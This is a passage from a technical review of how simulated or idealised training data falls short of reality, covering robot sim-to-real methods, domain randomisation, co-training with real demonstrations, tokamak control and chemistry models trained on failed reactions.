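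The approach has also worked on a second machine, the American tokamak DIII-D. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) reports that policies trained in simulation reached their targets from the first discharge, without further tuning. The quality of control appeared to depend strongly on whether the simulator reproduced how the plasma's kinetic parameters, such as its temperature, changed along with the magnetic field.

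*Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) cites related work on several other tokamaks, including EAST, HL-3 and EXL-50U, though at least one of the EXL-50U studies took place in a simulator calibrated to experiments. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (2026) describes an alternative to reinforcement learning, a network based on the equation for a plasma in magnetic equilibrium, which also achieved precise plasma shapes on TCV. The paper lists routine operation as a future goal, so this method, at least, is still experimental.

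### Causes of the gaps

| Case | What the training data lacked or got wrong | Main cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softened potentials | Atoms far from equilibrium | Missing rare states | One to ten extra calculations for each material |
| Potentials against experiment | Accurate and consistent quantum mechanics, as well as disordered minerals | Wrong physics and missing cases | None demonstrated |
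| Cyclone forecasts | Tropical storms above Category 2 | Missing rare events | Partial, from strong storms in another ocean |
| Gravitational-wave searches | Glitches, if the noise is Gaussian | Unmodelled noise | Real noise in training, with a suitable network |
| Tokamak control | Changes in the plasma's kinetic parameters, if the simulator omits them | Incomplete physics | A fuller simulator, with feedback during use |

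How hard it was to fix a gap in the training data depended on whether researchers could obtain the missing examples on demand. Chemists can run a DFT calculation for any arrangement of atoms, and gravitational-wave detectors record noise whenever they are running. Meteorologists cannot produce a Category 5 cyclone, so they have to use storms from other oceans or rely on a physical model to simulate one. Chemists who want to learn from failed reactions can at least rerun the experiments, though this costs money.

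Errors in a simulator's physics are harder to correct than uncertainty in its settings. Engineers can vary the settings at random when they know roughly which ones are uncertain, but this would not reconcile the two energy landscapes in the DFT data. That requires changing the calculations or training on measurements of real crystals.

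## Improving or varying the simulator: results from robotics

Robotics engineers correct the simulator where they can measure its errors and vary its settings at random where they cannot. Trials on real robots are slow and can damage the robots, so some of the most detailed comparisons use a second simulator in place of the real world.

### Sources of error in robot simulators

When a gripper closes on a plastic plug, both surfaces deform slightly, and the plug may stick, slip and stick again. Simulating this in detail would take too long. Aljalbout and colleagues explain in their survey that simulators instead use shortcuts, such as contact at single points or imaginary springs between surfaces. A policy may therefore learn a grasp that holds only in the simulator.

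Most simulators also assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once. Real motors take time to respond, their gears have some play, and very small commands may produce no movement. The manufacturer's control software adds filters and limits that customers usually cannot inspect. Delay causes the largest errors in fast movements. If a robot's foot moves at 2 metres per second, a delay of 20 milliseconds puts it 4 cm out of place.

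Cameras cause a separate set of errors, which many simulators leave out. Real depth cameras produce gaps at the edges of objects, and colour cameras add lens flare and distort fast-moving objects. Colour images are particularly hard to render realistically, so developers often train policies on depth images or point clouds, for which the difference between simulation and reality is smaller.

An engineer can measure the combined error in a simulated robot's motion by replay, sending it the commands from a real robot's recording and checking how far its motion departs from the recorded motion. Small errors add up, so a simulator can look accurate over a quarter of a second and poor over a full second.

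### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, a developer gives each uncertain simulator setting, such as friction, a range of values. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a value for each setting, which creates a slightly different simulated world. The developer trains a single policy to do well on average over all these worlds. If the real robot behaves as it would in one of them, the policy should work on it without further training.

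Suppose a 60 kg warehouse robot has to be able to stop within one metre. Its brakes can push back with at most 300 newtons, and its wheels slide if it slows down faster than μg, where μ is the friction coefficient of the floor and g is 9.8 m/s². With a payload of m kilograms, its greatest deceleration a and highest safe speed v are

a = min(μg, 300 / (60 + m)), v = √(2a)

The real floor has a friction coefficient of 0.4 and the real payload is 40 kg, so the robot could safely drive at 2.45 metres per second. The developer doesn't know the friction coefficient or the payload. If the penalty for a collision is very large, the policy will drive the robot at the highest speed that is safe in every simulated world.

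| Ranges | Friction | Payload (kg) | Learned speed (m/s) | Real stopping distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 0.6–0.8 | 0–20 | 2.74 | 1.25 |
| Suitable | 0.3–0.8 | 0–60 | 2.24 | 0.83 |
| Too wide | 0.05–1.0 | 0–200 | 0.99 | 0.16 |

With the narrow ranges, the robot fails to stop in time. With the wide ones it is safe, but it drives at 40% of the speed it could manage because it has to be ready for a floor as slippery as ice. A policy with memory could do better by braking hard once at low speed, sensing how quickly the robot slows down, and then choosing a speed to match.

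Sadeghi and Levine (2016) and Tobin and colleagues (2017) were early users of the method. Sadeghi and Levine trained a drone's vision-based controller entirely on rendered scenes with highly varied appearance. In 2018, OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate objects in a simulator that varied both the objects' appearance and physical settings such as friction. For its 2019 work on solving a Rubik's Cube, OpenAI widened the ranges of variation automatically as the policy succeeded. The developer then does not have to guess how much variation the policy can handle, but widening the ranges does not show where the real hand's properties lie within them.

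These successes do not show that random variation is enough by itself, because developers usually calibrate the simulator first and then vary the settings around the calibrated values, as Chen, Hu and colleagues point out in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021).

### When randomisation is enough in theory

Chen and colleagues proved limits on how much less reward a policy trained this way can earn than the best possible policy for the real robot. They model the simulator as a set of worlds, one of which behaves exactly like the real one, and assume that training finds the policy with the highest average reward across those worlds.

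In outline, the proof starts with M worlds and a strategy that loses at most C in each. The randomised policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most C and its total over all the worlds is at most MC. At worst, all of that loss falls on the real world. The braking robot shows how loss can fall there, since it gives up speed on the real floor to be safe on floors it will never meet.

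For the strategy with a small C, Chen and colleagues construct one that gathers information about which world it is in while it works. The resulting limit on the loss of the randomised policy is of order

D √(M³ H log(MH))

where H is the number of steps in the task and D limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state of the robot to any other. Apart from the logarithm, this grows with the square root of H. If a task becomes 100 times as long, the limit becomes about ten times as high, so the loss per step falls to about a tenth. A policy without memory cannot work out which world it is in, and in the worst case its loss grows in proportion to H.

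Settings such as friction can take any value in a range, so a realistic simulator has infinitely many worlds. The main term of the limit is then inversely proportional to the probability that a randomly drawn world is close to the real one. Doubling the range of one setting halves that probability, and doubling the ranges of ten settings divides it by 1,024. The limit describes the worst case, and an actual policy may lose far less, but it supports calibrating first and keeping the ranges modest.

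The theory makes two assumptions that matter in practice. It assumes that the simulated set includes the real robot. If a robot's ankles contain a mechanical linkage that the simulator leaves out, no choice of friction or payload will put the real robot in the set. The theory also assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other in a limited time. Chen and colleagues consider this natural for many robotics tasks, such as moving an arm to a new position. But a robot that has dropped and broken a glass cannot return to the state before the drop. They prove that the loss can be proportional to H without this assumption, so their guarantee does not cover the tasks where a single mistake does the most damage.

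### Fitting and correcting the simulator

System identification fits the simulator's settings to measurements of the real robot. An engineer replays recorded commands in the simulator with many settings and keeps the ones that best reproduce the recorded motion.

More than one combination of settings may fit the recordings. For example, when a robot slowly pushes a block across a table, the resistance depends on the friction coefficient multiplied by the block's weight, so a 2 kg block with a coefficient of 0.3 resists as much as a 1 kg block with a coefficient of 0.6. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that estimate how probable each combination is, instead of choosing one. A developer can then sample simulated worlds according to these probabilities, which combines system identification with domain randomisation.

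System identification also cannot correct an effect for which the simulator has no setting. A residual model can, because it is a network that learns the difference between the simulator and the real robot. Some residual models change the state that the simulator predicts. Others change the command before it enters the simulator, as in this formula:

next state = f_sim(s, a + Δ(s, a))

Here f_sim is the simulator, s is the robot's current state, a is the command, and Δ is the learned correction. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, Δ weakens the leg commands, so the simulated robot fails to jump, like the real one. The developer trains the policy further in the corrected simulator, then installs it on the robot without Δ because the real motors are already weak.

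In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) compared these methods on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 23 joints, which learned to imitate human movements from video. They trained policies in one simulator, IsaacGym, and used two others, IsaacSim and Genesis, in place of the real world. For system identification, they fitted the position of the body's centre of mass, the mass of its base and the response of the joint controllers.

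The table gives average errors in the robot's body position, in millimetres. The first two columns are for one-second replays, and the last two show how closely the finished policies followed the hardest movements.

| Method | Replay, IsaacSim | Replay, Genesis | Hard movements, IsaacSim | Hard movements, Genesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 80.8 | 82.5 | 148 | 175 |
| System identification | 77.6 | 76.5 | 165 | 186 |
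| Learned correction to the state | 68.1 | 50.2 | 137 | 190 |
| Learned correction to the command | 37.9 | 36.9 | 129 | 129 |

System identification reduced the replay error by only 4–7%. On hard movements in IsaacSim, the policy trained with it did worse than the uncorrected one. Its error also rose on hard movements in Genesis, but the increase was too small to be sure of, given the variation between runs. On easy movements in Genesis, it cut the error from 140 to 127 mm, about as much as the learned correction to the command. It probably helped when the movements were gentle enough for the fitted settings to account for most of the difference. The developers of a competing method ran this system identification and searched only a limited set of values, so a more thorough version might have done better.

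Matching the recordings more closely did not always produce a better policy. Gao and colleagues found that in IsaacSim, correcting the state gave a slightly smaller replay error than correcting the command, 21.5 mm compared with 22.9 mm, when posture was measured relative to the robot's own body. Yet policies trained with the state correction completed only two-thirds of the hard movements in that simulator, while those trained with the command correction completed all of them. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, which they say caused errors to build up over time. On those hard movements, the uncorrected policy also kept the robot's posture closer to the target than their own method did, with an error of 51.6 mm compared with 56.5 mm.

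They then tested the command correction on the real robot. It reduced the average position error from 61.2 to 50.2 mm in a kick that was in its training data, and from 159 to 112 mm in a one-legged balancing movement that was not. The second result is more encouraging because it suggests that the correction learned something about the robot and not just about the training movements. But these results cover only two movements, and the team did not run the other methods on the real robot, so whether the correction also outperforms system identification there is untested.

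Gao and colleagues estimated that correcting all 23 joints would take more than 400 recorded clips. The fast movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The team therefore collected 100 clips and corrected only the four ankle joints, whose mechanical linkage is hard to model. The resulting correction is similar to a learned actuator model, which predicts how a real joint or motor responds to a command and leaves the rest of the simulator unchanged.

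More data may not have helped much. In a simulated version of the experiment, increasing the number of samples from 4,300 to 43,000 reduced the finished policy's error by only 0.65%. A correction to the command is also limited to reproducing effects that some command could produce in the simulator. It can imitate a weak motor but would struggle to imitate a cable that catches on the robot's arm.

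### Policies that infer conditions during use

A correction learned from a robot's past behaviour does not help if the robot later picks up a heavier load. Some policies therefore estimate the current conditions as they run. The best known method is rapid motor adaptation (RMA). In simulated training, where the true friction and payload are known, a network compresses them into a short vector that the policy receives as an input. The real robot cannot measure friction directly, so it estimates the vector from its recent movements.

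This could avoid much of the performance lost by training on wide ranges. If the braking robot could estimate its friction and payload accurately, it could drive at 2.45 metres per second instead of 0.99, even after training on the widest ranges. The theory also supports this, because the memory that lets a policy identify its world keeps its loss from growing in proportion to the length of the task. Neither result was measured on a real robot, and both assume that the robot's movements reveal the conditions. Driving at a steady speed, for example, reveals almost nothing about a robot's brakes. Some developers have therefore trained policies solely to make informative movements before the main task begins.

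### Rebuilding a real scene in simulation

In a real-to-sim-to-real pipeline, the developer measures the place where the robot will work, reconstructs it in a simulator, trains the policy in simulation and then deploys it in the real place. Cameras and laser scanners record shape and appearance well, but they do not measure weight or friction. They also may not show how a cupboard door opens unless somebody opens it during the recording.

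In *HyperSim*, Dong, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested such a pipeline on a humanoid robot that had to take an object, such as a red plug, out of a deep bin and place it in one of two neighbouring bins. They scanned the surroundings with cameras and a laser scanner, and represented the scene as Gaussian splats, which are soft coloured blobs that together reproduce the view from any angle. The 3D models of the objects came from existing libraries or from a program that generates them from text. The scan therefore made the background look more realistic but did not improve the simulated physics of the grasp.

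The team also generated recovery data, which are examples of getting from an error back to normal operation. When the simulated gripper came close to the object, the program suddenly moved the object by up to 20 cm in each direction and turned it to a random angle, so the motion planner had to find a new way to reach it. The program did this up to three times in each attempt.

Dong and colleagues trained two policies, ACT and the larger π0. π0 is a vision-language-action model, which builds on a pretrained vision and language model and takes camera images and an instruction as input. They tested every version on the same 20 real starting positions. In the table, "reached" is the percentage of trials in which the gripper reached the right position to grasp the object, and "completed" is the percentage in which the robot finished the task within three attempts.

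| Training data | ACT, reached | ACT, completed | π0, reached | π0, completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic simulation | 10 | 5 | 45 | 55 |
| With moved objects | 45 | 15 | 75 | 70 |
| With moved objects and scanned background | 55 | 25 | 80 | 75 |
| 35 real demonstrations only | 70 | 60 | 85 | 70 |

Moving the objects helped both policies reach the target much more often. The scanned background added less. It increased the number of completed tasks by two out of 20 trials for ACT and by one for π0, differences that could easily be due to chance. Even the best result, 15 successes in 20 trials, is compatible with a true success rate from about 53% to 89%.

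For π0, simulated data alone worked about as well as 35 real demonstrations, but for ACT it was a poor substitute. Adding the 35 demonstrations to the full simulated set raised completion to 80% for ACT and 95% for π0.

In a harder test, a person moved the object while the robot was reaching for it. All the policies were versions of π0 that had also trained on the 35 real demonstrations. The version trained with basic simulated data reached the object in 6 of 20 trials, and the version trained with moved objects reached it in 16. First-attempt successes rose from 5 to 12. The scanned background changed neither number.

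This is good evidence that training on disturbances helps a robot cope with similar disturbances, but it is less clear why. In the basic data, the objects lay mostly near the centre of the bin and faced a limited range of directions, while the moved objects covered the whole bin at nearly every angle. The policy may have benefited from this wider coverage as much as from practice at recovering. Dong and colleagues could separate the two effects by generating undisturbed attempts with equally varied starting positions.

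### Company claims about closing the gap

The industrial robot maker ABB (2026) announced that its simulation product RobotStudio HyperReality would close the gap between simulation and reality "with up to 99% accuracy". NVIDIA, which supplies the product's graphics and simulation software, omitted "up to" from its own announcement. It is unclear from either phrase what ABB measured.

ABB's later explanation, *Closing the ‘Sim-to-Real’ gap*, describes the figure as a correlation of about 99% between simulated and real robot behaviour. ABB attributes it to a virtual controller that runs the same firmware as the physical one, so the simulated paths, acceleration and timing closely match the real ones. This is plausible, and a manufacturer is well placed to do it because it has access to its own control software, which outsiders cannot inspect. But the correlation concerns the robot's movement,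 not whether a trained policy completes its task. ABB does not describe the test procedure, the number of robots or the range of tasks.

If the 99% is a statistical correlation, it also allows large errors. Suppose a simulated arm stops at 100, 200 and 300 mm, and the real arm at 110, 210 and 310 mm. The correlation is perfect, although the real arm is 10 mm off every time. ABB says its separate calibration method reduces such errors from 8–15 mm to about 0.5 mm. The method is a form of system identification applied to the robot's geometry. ABB's claim about it is more useful than the 99% because a customer could check it with a measuring instrument.

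The press release also uses the figure for a pilot at the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, whose assembly robots are supposed to move from virtual training to the production line "with 99 percent accuracy". If this means that 99% of parts end up in the right place, it is a very different claim from a correlation between movements. The promised savings, including up to 80% less time for setup and commissioning, come from ABB's own analysis.

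World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes broader claims for a real-to-sim-to-real pipeline from SceniX, a simulation company that had just joined World Labs. World Labs says that robots learned complex manipulation tasks with no real training data and then worked reliably for hours. However, the pipeline builds its simulation from recordings of the real robot, the objects and demonstrations of the task. The policy may never train on these recordings directly, but someone still has to make them for each new task.

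World Labs also claims that its simulator predicts which policies will do better on real robots. This could be valuable even if the predicted success rates are wrong, because a developer could reject weak policies without testing them on hardware. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend measuring this predictive ability as the correlation between several policies' simulated and real scores. A constant error matters little for this purpose. If three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 70% of simulated trials and 60%, 50% and 40% of real ones, the simulator ranks them correctly, but a factory relying on the simulated rates would overestimate each policy's success rate by 30 percentage points.

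The ASAP and HyperSim teams each tested their own system, so their results are not independent either. These results are easier to judge because both teams describe their tasks and report results for versions without the new components. Gao and colleagues have also released their training and evaluation code, so other laboratories can check the comparisons between simulators.

### Walking compared with handling objects

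Robots trained in simulation have learned to walk over difficult terrain, but Aljalbout and colleagues say that errors in simulated contact are a particular problem for tasks such as grasping and assembly. A common explanation is that transfer succeeds where the relevant physics is simple enough for the simulator to model.

Walking also involves contact, but the same feet always touch the ground, and the next step can correct a small slip. A walking robot may not need a camera either. In ASAP, the policy received only the robot's joint positions and velocities, its rotation, the direction of gravity, its previous commands and its progress through the movement. The sorting robot had to find objects in camera images and grasp them in a narrow bin, so it faced errors in both rendering and contact. Contact may therefore not be the only reason it was less reliable.

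Still, the HyperSim trials suggest that contact caused much of the difficulty. After training on the full simulated data, ACT reached the right position in 11 of 20 trials but completed the task on the first attempt in only 4. Dong and colleagues attribute the failed first attempts mainly to unstable grasps and minor collisions with the bin walls.

Other results do not fit this explanation. π0 completed 75% of the sorting trials and ACT only 25%, although both learned from the same simulator and faced the same physics. Pretraining and model size must account for much of that difference. OpenAI's robot hand was in almost constant contact with the objects it turned, yet it is one of the best-known successes of training in simulation. Drones trained in simulation have beaten human champions in races, although no simulator can fully reproduce turbulent air.

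Feedback may be one reason why robot policies have transferred from simulation more successfully than the fault detectors trained on simulated robot arms. It helps a racing drone correct its course, just as it helped the tokamak controller. A gripper that misses a plug can usually try again, and allowing three attempts instead of one raised π0's success rate from 60% to 75%. A fault detector has no such opportunity, because it cannot change the signal it has misread.

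Engineers can also choose a task or a machine that is easier to simulate. Motors with a short and consistent delay are easier to model, and slow movements make the remaining delay less important. At 0.2 metres per second, a robot's foot moves only 4 mm during a delay of 20 milliseconds. A sorting robot can often work more slowly, but a robot that has to jump cannot, so its developers have to measure what its motors can do.

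## Mixing simulated and real data in training

Co-training adds real demonstrations to the simulated training data and, unlike calibration and domain randomisation, can leave the simulator unchanged. A demonstration is a recording of a task that pairs each observation, such as a camera image, with the action that a human operator or planning program took. The policy learns to imitate these actions, and its loss measures how far its own actions differ from them.

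### The mixing ratio

Co-training minimises a weighted sum of the average loss on simulated data and the average loss on real data:

L = α L_sim + (1 − α) L_real

The mixing ratio α lies between 0 and 1. In practice, the training program draws each example from the simulated set with probability α and from the real set otherwise. Suppose a developer has 10,000 simulated and 100 real demonstrations of equal length, and the program trains on batches of 256 examples.

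| α | Real examples per batch, on average | How often a real demonstration comes up, relative to a simulated one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256 | Only real ones |
| 0.5 | 128 | 100 times as often |
| 0.9 | 26 | 11 times as often |
| 0.99 | 2.6 | About equally often |
| 0.999 | 0.26 | A tenth as often |
| 1 | 0 | Never |

When α, the simulated share of the training data, is near 0, the policy learns almost entirely from the 100 real demonstrations and can memorise them, so it may grasp a cup only where the operator put it. When α is near 1, the policy learns behaviour that works in the simulator, even where the simulator is wrong. Pooling the two sets without reweighting gives an α of 0.99.

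The ratio of simulated to real data matters most when the two require different actions. Suppose the correct command is 10 mm in simulation but 14 mm in reality, because the real arm stops short of its target. A policy that minimises squared error and cannot distinguish the two cases will command 10α + 14(1 − α), where α is the simulated fraction of the training data. This gives 12 mm at α = 0.5 and 10.04 mm at α = 0.99. If the policy can distinguish simulated images from real ones, it can learn both commands.

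### Gains over real data alone

*Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (Maddukuri, Jiang et al., 2025) tested the method on two robots. A Franka Panda arm in a kitchen moved objects from the counter to a sink or a cabinet, and closed a cabinet door. A Fourier GR-1 humanoid moved a cup, put a milk carton on a shelf and poured a ball from a cup into a bowl. The researchers collected 50 real demonstrations for each kitchen task and 20 for each humanoid task.

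The simulated data was of two kinds. "Digital cousins" loosely copied each real task, with the same robot, goal and types of object. People gave a few dozen demonstrations in these simulations, and a program turned them into thousands by cutting them into segments and shifting the segments to fit new object positions. The other kind was a large set of simulated demonstrations of many tasks, which developers had made without the real tasks in mind.

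Average success rose from 45.3% with real data alone to 83.2% with both kinds of simulated data added. The paper's advertised 38% improvement is in percentage points, and the relative improvement is 84%. Adding only the digital cousins raised the average to about 81%, and adding only the general data raised it to about 75%.

The door-closing task accounts for much of the gain, because its success rate rose from 10% to 100%. The average gain across the other five tasks was 27 percentage points. With 100 real door demonstrations instead of 50, the policy trained only on real data reached 80%, so the original 50 were too few.

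Maddukuri and colleagues also tested three saved versions of each policy, with 10 to 36 trials each, and reported the best result, which inflates the scores. Chance variation is largest for success rates near 50%, so this selection probably raised the scores of the real-only policies at least as much as those of the co-trained ones.

In *Variable-Friction In-Hand Manipulation for Arbitrary Objects via Diffusion-Based Imitation Learning*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a similar gain with a different kind of robot, a gripper whose two fingers switch between high and low friction so that it can slide or turn an object without letting go. For each of five objects, they collected 100 real and 10,000 simulated demonstrations and trained with α = 0.5. A trial succeeded if the object ended within 5 mm and 5.7 degrees of its target.

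Average success was 32.0% with simulated data only, 54.0% with real data only and 71.3% with both. Co-training did not bring the same benefit for the hardest object, made of three joined cylinders. The simulator was unusually favourable to transfer because the team had calibrated and randomised it. The policy received the object's position from a tracking marker instead of camera images, so unrealistic rendering could not affect it.

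### Differences that mattered

In the kitchen and humanoid tests, success rates were higher when the simulated camera was roughly aligned with the real one. The simulator's default main cameras were about 37 cm from the roughly aligned positions and pointed 20 to 60 degrees off. Training on the default views reduced success from 67% to 56% on the sink task and from 95% to 70% on the cup task. The match did not have to be exact, since the team ignored the fisheye distortion of the humanoid's real camera and still reached 95%.

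More realistic images helped mainly when data were scarce. Maddukuri and colleagues used a video-generating model to make simulated scenes look real. With 20 real and 20 simulated demonstrations of the cup task, this raised the success rate from 48% to 70%. With 1,000 simulated demonstrations, the rate was 95% with or without the video model.

Performance suffered most when the behaviour in the simulated data didn't match the behaviour the task required. In one task, the humanoid had to put down a Rubik's cube with its left hand and pick it up with its right. The general simulated data for this robot contained only one-armed movements. A policy co-trained on them at α = 0.99 used one arm and almost always failed.

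Tuning the simulator's physics made no difference on the cup task, but success was 95% with or without it, leaving almost no room for improvement. The result is therefore only weak evidence that physics is unimportant. *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing* (Wei, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) found that physics mattered a good deal when a robot used a rod to push a T-shaped block across a table to a target position. The two results can both be right, because friction affects a sliding block throughout the task, whereas a cup moves with the hand once the robot has a firm grip.

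Wei and colleagues used a second simulator in place of the real world so they could remove one difference at a time and test each policy 200 times. The policy did 15.5% better when they removed the difference in physics. Removing only the visual difference made it slightly worse, because the images no longer identified the environment and the two environments required different actions, as in the example of the 10 mm and 14 mm commands. An extra input that identified the environment restored the lost performance. Once the physics matched, removing the visual difference helped.

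Four policies trained on real data also retained information about the environment, since a simple classifier that read their last internal layer could tell simulated from real inputs with 74–93% accuracy. This casts doubt on Dong and colleagues' explanation that co-training works by encouraging features that are the same in both domains. It is also another reason to be cautious about aligning features, because perfect alignment would remove the information a policy needs to choose between two different actions.

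### How the gain grows with each kind of data

Wei and colleagues trained policies for the pushing task on 10, 50 or 150 real demonstrations and tested them on a real robot. With real data alone, the policies succeeded in 2, 10 and 20 of 20 trials. The best of several co-training mixtures raised this to 14 trials with 10 real demonstrations and 19 with 50, and every mixture beat real data alone at those two sizes. With 150 real demonstrations, co-training could not improve the success rate because real data alone had already succeeded in every trial.

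Success dropped almost abruptly as the share of real data approached zero, so even a small share was valuable. Adding simulated demonstrations improved or maintained performance and made the choice of α less critical. In the larger experiment with two simulators, however, the benefit eventually levelled off, and only more data from the target environment raised the ceiling. The error in the policy's predicted actions roughly followed a power law:

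error ∝ N_sim^(−0.285) × N_real^(−0.587)

Under this formula, doubling the simulated data reduces the error by 18%, and doubling the real data reduces it by 33%. Achieving a 33% reduction with simulated data alone would take about four times as much of it. The exponents apply to one task, and the "real" data behind them came from the second simulator. The error also seemed to flatten for the largest simulated sets, so the formula may be too optimistic there.

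Wei and colleagues attribute the levelling off to coverage. They compared a policy's actions on the real robot with the closest examples in its training data. Most of these examples were real, although the policy had been trained on ten times as many simulated demonstrations as real ones. It seemed to rely on simulated data mainly in situations missing from the real data, and more simulated data adds little once those gaps are filled.

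An experiment by Maddukuri and colleagues supports this explanation. They removed all real demonstrations in which the object lay in the middle of the work area, then tested the robots with objects placed there. Adding simulated data that covered the whole area raised the success rate from 11% to 28% for the arm and from 43% to 100% for the humanoid.

Yan and colleagues found a limit to the benefit of real data too. For an object that combined a cube and a cylinder, the success rate with co-training rose from 33.3% without real demonstrations to 70% with 100 and 93.3% with 200, but adding more did not raise it further. There was little room left for improvement at 93.3%, so more real demonstrations might still help with a harder object. Training first on simulated data and then on the 200 real demonstrations gave only 76.7%, compared with 73.3% for the real demonstrations alone. Wei and colleagues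 also got better results from mixing the two datasets than from using one after the other.

### A humanoid that did best without real data

*Zero-HLM* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favourable result for mixing. A Unitree G1 humanoid had to carry a banana to a basket, squat to pick up a hat and put it on a cabinet, and use both hands to carry a basket to a stool, shutting a cabinet door with its foot on the way. The team reconstructed the scene in simulation from smartphone images, and operators performed 15 demonstrations of each task in the simulator. The team generated further simulated demonstrations from these and used them to train GR00T N1.7, a vision-language-action model. The table shows how many of 20 real trials each version of the model completed.

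| Demonstrations per task | Banana | Hat | Basket | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 real | 8 | 11 | 9 | 46.7% |
| 100 simulated | 7 | 10 | 9 | 43.3% |
| 800 simulated | 12 | 15 | 13 | 66.7% |
| 100 real and 400 simulated | 9 | 11 | 8 | 46.7% |
| 100 real and 800 simulated | 11 | 12 | 9 | 53.3% |

Adding 400 simulated demonstrations to the real ones left the average unchanged, and adding 800 raised it by 6.7 points. Both policies trained on mixed data scored below the one trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone, so adding the real data to those 800 appears to have made the policy worse.

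The evidence for harm is weak. Across all three tasks, the larger mixture succeeded in 32 of 60 trials and the simulation-only policy in 40 of 60, a difference of 13 percentage points (95% confidence interval about −4 to 31). Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take around 200 trials per policy. The small gain from adding simulated data to the real set could also be due to chance.

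Yang and colleagues suggest that the remaining visual difference between simulated and real images limits co-training. They tested this on the banana task with 25 real demonstrations from the lower part of the table and 25 simulated ones from the upper part. A policy trained on this mixture succeeded in 2 of 5 trials in the upper part and 4 of 5 in the lower. They then replayed the simulated movements on the real robot and used real images from the replay in place of the simulated ones, keeping the simulated actions. A policy trained on the new mixture succeeded in all ten trials.

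This suggests that the simulated actions were sound, but the test may exaggerate the visual problem. In the first mixture, every real image showed a banana in the lower part of the table. A policy that could tell real images from simulated ones could therefore have learned to reach low whenever the image was real. Replacing the images removed that shortcut. In the main experiment, the real and simulated demonstrations covered matching positions, so there was no such shortcut and the visual difference may have mattered less.

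### Possible reasons for the disagreement

One possible reason is that the simulated demonstrations in *Zero-HLM* were nearly as good as real ones. With 100 demonstrations of either kind, the success rate was almost the same, so adding 100 real demonstrations to 800 simulated ones might change little. For the gripper, real data were much better than simulated data and presumably contained information that the simulated data lacked. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in the sorting trials by Dong and colleagues, π0 also did about as well on simulated data as on real data, yet it improved when trained on both.

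The mixing ratio is another possible explanation. Yang and colleagues list their mixtures as 1:4 and 1:8, the proportions of the demonstrations they had, and give no results for other weightings of the same data. In the cup task, Maddukuri and colleagues got their best success rate, 95%, at α = 0.99, but it fell to as low as 60% when they raised α to 0.995 and 0.999. To find out whether the real data hurt performance on the G1, the team could train on the same 900 demonstrations at several ratios, with and without an input that identifies simulated data, and run many more trials.

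### Comparisons at equal cost

Most of these experiments compare a real data set with the same set plus thousands of simulated demonstrations. A developer with a fixed budget also needs to know whether to spend the simulator money on more real data instead. Two results come close to making that comparison. In the two-handed task, 50 real and 1,000 simulated demonstrations gave 50% success, compared with 30% for 100 real ones. For the cube and cylinder, 100 real and 10,000 simulated demonstrations took 1.5 hours to collect and gave 70% success, while 200 real ones took two hours and gave 73.3%. Neither comparison includes the work of building and calibrating the simulator.

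At the rates Yang and colleagues report, collecting 100 real demonstrations of each of the three tasks takes about 8 hours, excluding setup. Generating 800 simulated demonstrations of each takes about 38 hours, plus 7 hours to reconstruct the scene and objects. In 38 hours, operators could have collected roughly 470 real demonstrations per task, but the team did not test a policy trained on that many. An hour of simulation may still be cheaper, because it needs computers instead of an operator and a robot.

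The power law from the pushing task gives a rough guide to dividing a budget between real and simulated data. If each demonstration has a fixed price and the formula holds, the error is lowest when real data receive 0.587 / (0.285 + 0.587), or about 67%, of the money, whatever the prices are. With the exponents that Wei and colleagues found for the policy's training loss on new examples, the share is 54%. Neither figure includes the fixed cost of the simulator, which could be too high for a single task but worthwhile for a factory that reuses the same simulated workcell for fifty.

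The missing experiment would compare training on real data alone, simulated data alone and a mixture of the two, all with the same total budget. That budget would include the simulator, the operators and the robot trials needed to choose the mixing ratio α.

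## Failed experiments as training data in chemistry and materials science

Chemists can end up with idealised training data without using a simulator, because they tend to publish the reactions that worked and leave the others in their notebooks. Suppose a reaction succeeds in 90% of attempts under condition A and 20% under condition B, with a yield of 80% whenever it succeeds. After 100 attempts under each condition, the records look like this.

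| | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 90 | 20 |
| Average yield, successes only | 80% | 80% |
| Average yield, failures counted as zero | 72% | 16% |

If reactions succeed 90% of the time under condition A and 20% under condition B, but the successful ones have similar yields, a model trained only on the yields of the successes would rate the two conditions as equal. Counting how often each condition appears in the literature could also mislead. If chemists tried A 100 times and B 900 times and published only the successes, they would report about 90 with A and 180 with B, so B would look better established.

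Averages that include the failures also lose information. A condition that yields 72% every time has the same average as A, but a chemist with only enough starting material for one attempt might prefer it. Recording each attempt separately is better because a model can then predict both the chance of success and the yield when the reaction succeeds.

### A model trained on one laboratory's notebooks

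Raccuglia and colleagues (2016), at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, trained a model on failed as well as successful reactions. They studied templated vanadium selenites, crystals containing vanadium, selenium, oxygen and an organic component. Their database held nearly 4,000 reactions from a decade of work in one laboratory, according to Scientific American's *Lab Failures Turn to Gold in Search for New Materials*. Physics Today's *Machine learning algorithm creates successful chemical reactions from failed experiments* (2016) explains that the database combined published successes with failures the team had to transcribe from unpublished notes. The model learned to predict whether a mixture would form crystals, using these outcomes as labels.

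The team then tested the model in the laboratory on amines (organic ingredients) that nobody had yet tried in this synthesis. ChemistryViews reports that the reactions the model recommended succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. The success rate did not depend on how closely a new amine resembled the known ones, so the model was probably doing more than copying the most similar earlier reaction.

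New experiments are a much better test than held-back data, but this test compared the model with chemists rather than with a model trained without the failures. The model could use thousands of reactions at once and had calculated properties of each ingredient, and either advantage might explain the difference of 11 percentage points. The chemists presumably also remembered some of their own failures.

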